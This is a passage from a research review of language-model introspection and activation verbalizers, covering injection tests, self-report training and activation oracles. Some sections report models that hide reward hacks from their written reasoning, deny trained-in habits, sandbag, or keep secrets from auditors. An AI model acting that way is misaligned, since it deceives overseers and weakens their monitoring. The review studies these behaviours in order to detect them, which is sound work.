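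### A model whose answer stays "no"

A cautious observer would also make few correct detections and raise no false alarms, like the person with good eyesight who says "yes" to only 16 per cent of flashes. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about the injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only through what its attention steps retrieved from earlier positions. They began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

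An injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, so anyone reading the model's replies would have concluded that it noticed nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can use its earlier hidden states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was then 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one, though "no" was still the likelier answer on average.

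A document arguing that models can introspect seems to have made the model's output separate the two cases far better, not just made the model readier to say "yes". If we treat the probabilities as hit and false alarm rates, the signal detection formula gives a rise in sensitivity ($d'$) from about 0.1 to about 2.2.

The logit lens showed a difference between runs with and without an injection, starting around layer 48 of 64. The difference peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

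Answers to control questions with obvious answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. But answers to control questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, so an injection may also shift answers that were already uncertain.

It is also unclear why the document helped. When the model was given meaningless filler instead and asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it did even better, averaging 84 per cent accuracy over trials with and without an injection. It may have answered this vaguer question from the concept's ordinary influence, without recognising anything as injected. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

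### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's measure of success combines noticing an injection with naming the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and measured the two abilities separately. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported detecting between 3.6 and 53.9 per cent of injections, but named the right concept on only 1.3 to 13.9 per cent of trials. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of its wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

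If the models could perceive some of the content, their wrong guesses should resemble the injected concepts, but Lederman and Mahowald found no such resemblance. However, the model that graded the replies was told to be extremely lenient, so it may have counted near misses as correct, leaving mostly unrelated guesses among the wrong ones.

Their other experiments don't rely on wrong guesses. In one, they wrote the concept's name into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it unprompted. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by at most 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen claimed detection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Its wrong guesses came early, about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came up to 43 words in.

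Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. It guesses right because the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word, as in Lindsey's "love" example. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of human self-explanation.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that partly contradicts this. After removing the injection, they asked their model to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list. A late layer favoured the right number 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". A tendency to say "death" cannot explain choosing the right number. But they concede to Lederman and Mahowald that the injected information may have persisted without the model recognising it as injected.

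Lederman and Mahowald also found more bias towards "yes" than Lindsey had. In many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had been injected as to say that it had been. Even at a setting where it distinguished the two cases, on 29 per cent of trials it reported feeling as though it had hands, and on 16.3 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias does not fully explain those reports, but the raw detection rate overstates how much is left to explain.

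### Telling an injection from a suggestion

The first of Singh and colleagues' two objections concerns studies other than Lindsey's. In a 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the word vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed the text. These classifiers matched or beat the models at predicting the labels. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

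They found a similar result for a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they would hold to a fact when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B had predicted one set of labels for this strength with 48 per cent accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57 per cent. So neither study shows that models have privileged access to their own states, although a better version of either might.

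This objection does not apply to Lindsey's test, because the text is the same with and without an injection. The second objection is that "someone altered my hidden states" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials, so the model's answers cannot show which it has detected. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

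Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also often classified the obsession trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt manipulated me" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose no interference.

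This undermines the claim that the models detect injections as such. It is weaker evidence that they cannot observe their states, because a model could notice a thought and still be wrong about where it came from, just as someone can have a tune in their head without knowing where they heard it. Singh and colleagues allow for this possibility. The manipulation was also visible in the prompt, so a model could have passed the test by reading it, without introspection. The failure may partly reflect how poorly these models understood the task.

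### What happens inside the network

One reply to such objections is to trace how the model produces the report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found features they call gates, which are active by default and promote the answer "no". Earlier layers contain a very large number of "evidence carriers", each sensitive to certain kinds of disturbance. An injection activates some of these carriers, which together switch the gates off. When Macar and colleagues held the gates at their normal level during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

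They also tested whether some vectors just point towards "yes". If that were the whole explanation, a vector and its exact opposite could not both make the model report an injection. For pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, the difference between the two vectors and the reverse of that difference both made the model report an injection 23.3 per cent of the time.

Pretraining alone did not produce the ability to detect injections. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released versions from several stages of training, and the ability appeared when they trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. But post-training also suppresses the ability. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its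 false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. If models learn to deny having inner states, that would explain why the "yes" in Pearson-Vogel's model fades in the last layers, though nobody has checked whether the same features are responsible.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that a model cannot solve just by tending to answer "yes". They kept the text the same and injected a vector at one of ten marked positions, or at none, and the model had to identify which. A model guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time.

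| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These rates describe favourable cases, because Zou and colleagues first selected the 300 concepts each model located best. The models did worse than chance with random vectors of the same size, so the size of a disturbance is not enough for a model to locate it. They also did poorly when Zou and colleagues put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting its vector. This difference between injected and written concepts partly answers Singh and colleagues, although adding a stray word to the text is a much milder manipulation than ordering a model to be obsessed with a concept.

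Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. One group, in the middle layers, influences whether the model reports an injection. The other, one or two heads in a later layer, helps select the position. The researchers combined the first group's output from an injection at one position with the second group's output from an injection at another. The model usually named the position from the second group's output. Macar and colleagues had found that detection in their own test depended mostly on the MLP steps and little on attention. The two studies used different models and tasks, so there may be no single mechanism for reporting injections.

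### States that nobody has tampered with

Injections are useful because the experimenter knows the right answer, but models do not meet them in ordinary use. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied a state that every language model has and that researchers can measure exactly, its preference for one piece of text over another. They gave 21 open models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical point. They measured each model's preference directly from its probabilities, and also by asking which sentence was better:

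$$\Delta_{\mathrm{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{meta}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log\frac{P(\text{"1"} \mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"} \mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{"2"} \mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"} \mid p_2)}\Big]$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sentences, $p_1$ is a question that lists $S_1$ first, and $p_2$ is the same question with $S_2$ first. Averaging over the two orders cancels any preference for the first option.

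Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, so the models understood the question. But on the sentence pairs where models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. This suggests that the answers came from general knowledge about grammar, which similar models share, rather than from access to the model's own preferences.

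The grammar test may be too demanding, because no single hidden state has to contain the probability of a whole sentence. In a fairer second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text, a preference that a model computes at a single position. Some of the texts were nonsense or random words, so there was no correct answer for all the models to agree on. Song and colleagues again found no advantage for a model's reports about itself, though they acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did find such an advantage in *Looking Inward*, but only after fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour.

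Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control a state to which they have privileged access. In human neurofeedback, many people learn to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on a pattern in their brain activity. Ji-An and colleagues had reported something similar in language models, but those models could infer from the examples what the experimenters were measuring, such as whether a sentence described a kind act.

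Aoki and colleagues removed that clue. They told four open models to repeat the same sentence on each of 50 turns and to maximise a score, which a probe secretly computed from their hidden states. The probe measured, for instance, how positive the hidden states were. In some sessions the score rewarded positive states and in others negative ones.

The two kinds of session differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, more than chance would produce. But the effects were small, and more than half of them came from a single set of sentences about films. In the middle layer, the hidden states for those sentences drifted towards the positive whichever way the score worked, even when it was random.

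The feedback experiment is weak evidence that models can control their internal states, but it isn't evidence that they can't. The probes were right only 73 per cent of the time on average, so the feedback was noisy. The models also had to work out what to think about from the score alone, whereas Lindsey's models were told to think about aquariums and could represent them while copying out an unrelated sentence.

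### Dependence or monitoring

In the injection experiments, researchers changed a model's internal state while keeping the text fixed, and the model's reports changed. Some reports therefore depend causally on internal states, and this dependence does not pass through the visible text. In several models, researchers can also strengthen or suppress the reports by intervening on particular components. The effect is unreliable and varies greatly with the wording of the prompt, but the models' general tendency to agree cannot explain all of it.

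Whether the models monitor their states depends partly on what counts as monitoring. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internally caused anomaly counts as introspective access, provided the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that some part of the network represents the state *as* a state. They suggest looking for a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and follows the abnormality itself rather than a cue that usually comes with it. The rest of the network should also use this signal, for example to express doubt.

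Macar's gates are partial evidence for the first of these, since many different injected vectors switch them off. Lindsey's experiment with the out-of-place word is partial evidence for the second, because the model apparently used its earlier states to decide whether it had meant to say the word. The third remains largely untested. Tests with random vectors show that the model isn't simply responding to the size of a disturbance, but the obsession trials suggest that it may be responding to any unusual emphasis on a concept. By this stricter standard, nobody has yet shown that a language model monitors its hidden states.

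Even under the more generous standard, Haiku's account of how it adds would not be trustworthy. A model that detects a foreign vector reports that something is out of place but often cannot say what. To explain its addition, Haiku would have to describe a normal computation, with nothing out of place. The comparison of two words is the test closest to that task, and the models' reports in that test revealed nothing that a nearly identical model could not have supplied.

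## Training a model to describe what it computes or has learned

Training can make a model's reports about itself more accurate. In some experiments, this happened even though the training data contained no such reports.

### Rules learned from examples

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to predict distances from "City 50337" to known cities. One training example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no example said so, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away. The researchers then asked the model which city this was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The model gave the right answers more often than it gave those same answers when asked about other hidden cities.

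The same approach worked to some degree on four other tasks. Models trained only on the results of coin flips could state how biased the coin was. Models trained on pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, could write the function that linked them (divide by three and round down) and compute its inverse.

A fine-tuned model might work out the rule only when asked, by recalling its training examples. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning, and did not let it reason in writing. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on three of the five, so the fine-tuned models had probably inferred the rules during training. They were still unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. It also did worse than the larger GPT-4 on all four tasks that both models attempted.

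These models did far better than Allen-Zhu and Li's, which could recite biographies but not answer questions about them. Treutlein and colleagues started with models that had already learned where Paris was and how to answer questions. They also worded their training examples in many ways, which Allen-Zhu and Li found important.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can also describe their own new habits. They fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, and the models could then report which tendency they had, though the examples never described it (recounted in *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) point out that many of these reports came from measuring how likely the model was to produce a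 word the researchers had chosen, such as "risky", and that most were not free descriptions.

The models may have detected their new tendency, or learning to choose riskily may also have made them more likely to call themselves risky. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) provides evidence that training can have the second effect. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" when it could choose only from the 50 words used in training, although the fine-tuning had included no such questions. Learning an answer to a prompt seems to change the answers to questions about that prompt too, so a model can describe itself correctly without observing itself.

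### Asking a model to define a new word

Hewitt and colleagues got free-form descriptions from a model without changing its existing weights. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and trained only that word's vector. The training data were 2,100 requests that ended "Give me a [new word] answer", each paired with a reply that showed the intended behaviour, such as flattery. They then asked the model what the word meant.

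For a word trained on wrong answers, the model wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". That sounds right, but the model could be making it up. Hewitt and colleagues therefore replaced the new word in a request with the model's description of it, and checked whether the description produced the same behaviour. If $x$ is the average score for the behaviour, the result is

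$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{base}}}$$

where $x_{\text{base}}$ is the model's usual score and $x_{\text{training}}$ is the score of the training replies.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
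| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

Some synonyms worked although they made no sense to people. For example, one of the model's suggestions for one-sentence answers was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model.

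Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the long descriptions by summarising the small model's answers to twelve questions, and may have picked up behaviour that those answers displayed but did not describe. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like". A description can also pass the test without being accurate. For example, the description for wrong answers calls for replying with a random word or a string of characters. Such a reply would certainly be wrong, but most people would not describe a wrong answer that way. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, acknowledges that nobody has yet established when a model can describe what it has learned in this way.

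### Reporting how much each factor counted

Plunkett and colleagues gave models preferences whose exact strength they knew. They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character chose whichever option $o$ had the higher total

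$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights each character gave to the attributes. The models' later choices closely followed the intended weights (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

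| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after also training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row covers characters whose weights were not used in the training on reports, so the models had not memorised the answers. Common sense does not explain the results either, because the weights were random and the original models could not guess them. The best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

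Training on reports also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled, such as those they used when choosing cereal for Jean Valjean. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models could base both the choice and the report on common sense about what Jean Valjean would want. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, and they acknowledge that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to report them, much as in the first-word experiment.

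### Explaining features and causes

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what happens inside a network. In one task, they took a feature from Llama-3.1-8B, fed its vector to a copy of the model as if it were a word, and trained the copy to say what kinds of text activate the feature. The reference descriptions came from an existing automatic method. On features left out of training, the copy's descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for how well they matched the reference descriptions. Reusing the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and an untrained copy given five attempts scored 40.1.

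The training carried over less well to whole hidden states. Li and colleagues measured how well a description predicted where the vector would be active for these states. The trained copy scored 49.7 and the untrained copy scored 43.3.

Two other tasks were about causes. In one, the model had to predict how its answer would change if researchers replaced part of a hidden state. In the other, it had to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if they removed a hint such as "Hint: A". The table shows how often each explainer correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change and what the new answer would be.

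| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Replacing part of a hidden state | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. A simpler explanation for features is that a model can read its own vectors because they are in the format it uses internally, just as someone can read notes in their own language without having written them. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, scoring 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did poorly at first, but its score on whole hidden states rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers started it off with a translation between the two models' formats. Li and colleagues also think that similarity between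 hidden states explains which models did well, but they count this as a form of privileged access. It doesn't meet the stricter standard of Song and colleagues, because another model that is similar enough does equally well.

A shared format can't directly explain the result for hints, because those questions consist only of text. But a model can predict what it would answer without the hint by internally answering the question with the hint left out. This gives it an advantage over another model in predicting that answer, but requires no knowledge of *how* it reaches the answer.

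Even this advantage does not appear in every study. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how their own replies to realistic prompts would change, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. The originals were more useful for predicting what the model would do next, even when the replacements came from stronger models.

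### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

A model that has only memorised a description of itself should go on giving it after its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this with Qwen3-8B. They recorded how its answers changed when they removed a hint, then trained it to predict those changes while discouraging its answers from drifting. If $M_0$ is the original model and $M$ the model in training, the quantity they minimised was

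$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is large when $M$ gives a low probability to the correct explanation $e$ of $M_0$'s behaviour. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is large when $M$'s answers $y$ to ordinary questions $x$ differ from $M_0$'s.

The model's answers still drifted a little, so on some questions the explanations in the training data no longer matched its behaviour. Of the model's own explanations on these questions that matched either its old or its new behaviour, 79 per cent matched the new, though the training had rewarded only descriptions of the old. The figure was 82 per cent when the model predicted its moral judgements of people's stories and 63 per cent when it predicted its refusals. With $\lambda$ set to zero, behaviour drifted much further and the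 explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues then trained a model on answers to nonsense questions while also training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. Without any training on explanations of its nonsense answers, the model predicted with 90.5 per cent accuracy how removing a hint would change them. A model trained to explain itself but not trained on the nonsense questions did no better than chance.

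They also looked for shared computation by copying hidden states from one question to another at many layers and positions. Changes that strongly affected the model's answer tended to strongly affect its explanation too (correlation 0.89). Some correlation is expected because the request for an explanation contains the original question. But the correlation was only 0.53 in the model trained with $\lambda$ at zero, so the training seems to have linked explanation and behaviour more closely.

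### Training that removes reports

Models that reason in writing before they answer do not always mention what decided the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with hints. The models often left a hint out of their reasoning even when it had changed their answer. Li and colleagues found a similar failure when they asked a model about hints directly. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half.

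Training can make such omissions more common. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for "reward hacks", ways to score well without properly doing the task, had mistakenly been applied to a model's written reasoning as well. To estimate the effect, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words about hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by about 26 per cent, the model was committing about four times as many unmentioned hacks by the end.

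In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The figures cover only what the model wrote unprompted, so it may have been able to report a hack if asked.

Training can also bring back reports that a model has learned to suppress. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made each copy describe its own habit. They added the adapter to 56 models that other researchers had trained to have a worrying habit and to deny it. Of these, 50 described their habit correctly at least once, so learning to deny it had evidently not erased the information.

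The adapter also produces false reports. With it, two models that deliberately underperformed reported doing so in 33.0 per cent of replies, but models with other bad habits reported deliberate underperformance in 15.8 per cent. With the adapter, a model trained to exploit biases in its own scoring reported 16 of 52 specific habits, up from 2 without it, but never the goal behind them. The adapter was also less effective for habits that the model already had when the adapter's training began. Its success rate for two such habits was 8 and 10 per cent, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when researchers added the same habits afterwards.

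### Existing knowledge or a new skill

A model that learns to describe itself may be redescribing what it already knows, in Karmiloff-Smith's sense, or it may be learning a separate skill, like the one Haiku uses to explain addition.

Neologism learning is the clearest case of a model using an ability it already had, because training changes only one word's vector. But the model depends on the researchers' training to put the behaviour into the form of a word, which it can then define because it can already define words. Li and colleagues' training looks more like teaching a new skill, given how badly the untrained models did. Still, the model learned to describe its own features quickly. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, it reached 71 per cent of its final score, compared with 35 per cent for Qwen3-8B learning to describe the same features. The model seems to have already had much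 of what it needed, though this may be only the right internal format.

Guo and colleagues' results are the hardest to explain as a separate skill, because their models' explanations matched behaviour that no explanation in the training had described. But the models were predicting their own answers, which they could do by working out each answer, without being able to describe how they reached it. A person can likewise predict their answer to 36 plus 59 without explaining how they add.

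*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a stricter test for explanations that name a cue, such as a hint. While the model writes its explanation, researchers replace its internal representation of the cue with that of a different cue. The explanation should shift towards the new cue more than it does after a similar change that carries no information about any cue.

Researchers could use the same idea to distinguish redescription from a new skill by applying it to methods instead of cues. Suppose a model can add in two ways that always give the same total, and researchers can switch between them from inside the network. They would train the model to explain other skills, never addition, and then ask how it had added two numbers. Working out the answer again would not help it identify the method, since the total would be the same. If its explanation changed whenever the method did, the model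 would be drawing on knowledge it already used to add. If it described carrying the 1 whichever method it used, the training would have taught it only to explain the skills it had practised explaining.

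## Using a second model to translate internal states into text

When a model cannot describe its own hidden states, a second model may be able to. This second model, called an *activation verbalizer*, is usually a copy of the first that receives a hidden state as part of its prompt and writes about it. A probe reads one chosen property and the Jacobian lens lists single tokens, but a verbalizer can write whole sentences. Because the verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, what it writes may come from that knowledge instead of the hidden state.

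### From inserting a hidden state to asking about it

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) needs no training. A researcher records the hidden state at the last token of a text and inserts it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is" (described in Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025). The model completes the second prompt using what it can extract from the inserted state. It has not been trained to do this, and the wording of the second prompt can strongly affect the result.

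LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced the same year, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about hidden states. The training needs correct answers, but nobody has a list of what a hidden state contains. The researchers therefore gave the target model (the one under study) an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its hidden states during the conversation that followed. They then trained the verbalizer on questions whose answers depended on the instruction, such as what tone the assistant was using.

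Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. Besides LatentQA questions, they used yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. More than half of the examples asked for the tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones, which requires no human labelling. To insert a recorded state $v$ at a placeholder token, they added it to the oracle's own early hidden state $h$:

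$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The formula scales $v$ to the length of $h$, so the oracle can accept states from different layers or the difference between two states.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on four tasks unlike those used in training. In three of them, the target model had learned to keep a secret: a word it could only hint at, the user's gender, or an encoded instruction. The oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal states. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent, though prompting the target model worked better than either. The fourth task used models fine-tuned on bad advice, such as risky investments. The oracle received the change that fine-tuning had made to the hidden states, and helped an auditing program identify the kind of advice about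 as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

The oracles were copies of the target models from before the fine-tuning, so they could not have learned the secrets from their own training. This makes these tests much more convincing than most.

### Reading the state or reading the text

Earlier tests were easier to pass. Li and colleagues re-examined a set of questions such as which currency the United States uses. The text names the country, so a language model can supply the currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA was right 64 per cent of the time on average, and Patchscopes 38 per cent. Llama was also right 64 per cent of the time when given only the text. They then trained a model to rebuild the text from the hidden states, and found that answering from the rebuilt text mostly matched the verbalizers. A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering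 the input and answering from its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers report any knowledge that comes from the target model by fine-tuning target models on biographies of invented people. The LatentQA verbalizer gave the right favourite board game 42 per cent of the time when the facts fitted what the names suggested, but only 1 per cent when the facts were shuffled among the people. When the facts were made-up words, the verbalizer scored zero on every question. It still scored zero after training on a larger set of such biographies, although a linear probe on the target's hidden states averaged 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

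Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test. They recorded hidden states from sentences such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracles for the person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35 per cent of the time. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so the improvement suggests that they extracted some information from the hidden states. They still missed most of the information, since the fine-tuned open models themselves correctly answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about these people.

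Since verbalizers recover text, one approach is to make that step explicit. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the source text from a hidden state, then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. A reader can check the reconstruction, but the method is poorly suited to finding conclusions that a model has drawn from a text but that the text doesn't state.

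Anthropic's summary of the oracle work describes a subtler error. The target model may represent several clues about a user without combining them. An oracle may infer from these clues that the user is Irish, and a researcher would then mistake the oracle's inference for the target model's own.

### Vague answers and a default "no"

People who tried the released oracles on a model's written reasoning in early 2026 found them hard to use, and about half of the answers were vague or generic. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B received problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. The experimenters chose phrases that the model wrote for both kinds of problem, such as "No, because it's a", and gave the oracle the hidden states for those words alone. If the oracle were reading the model's state rather than just the words, its answers should often have differed between the two kinds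 of problem, but they were the same in 53 of 54 cases.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) traced another apparent failure to the scoring. When asked whether a user's opinion had swayed a model, the original oracle was right only half the time because it usually said "No". But its logit margin separated swayed from unswayed cases with an AUC of 0.83. The oracle was biased toward one answer, like the small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic problem.

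Bauer and colleagues also wrote better training questions. They had a language model split a piece of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that could not be answered from the text of the first. Together with changes such as feeding in several layers at once, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles still make up details. A simple remedy is to ask ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight attempts agree. On the secret-word task, this kept 19 per cent of the cases and was right in 94 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent for single answers. This method cannot detect a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

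### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn mostly from questions whose answers somebody already knows, and researchers auditing a model often don't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided both problems by scoring descriptions automatically. Their verbalizer takes a hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second model, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to produce the original numbers. If $R(z)$ is its attempt, training minimises the average squared error

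$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

They report the result as variance explained, $1 - L/\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2$, where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Both models start as copies of the target, except that the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read text excerpts and summarized what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the hidden states at those points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden states from the summaries. At this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states.

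The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt but no reference answer. The verbalizer writes descriptions, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the states from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it wrote after the warm start. For three Claude models, the variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, such as identifying a user's occupation from context.

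The method takes a lot of compute. Training the pair for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state.

### Why a false description can reconstruct well

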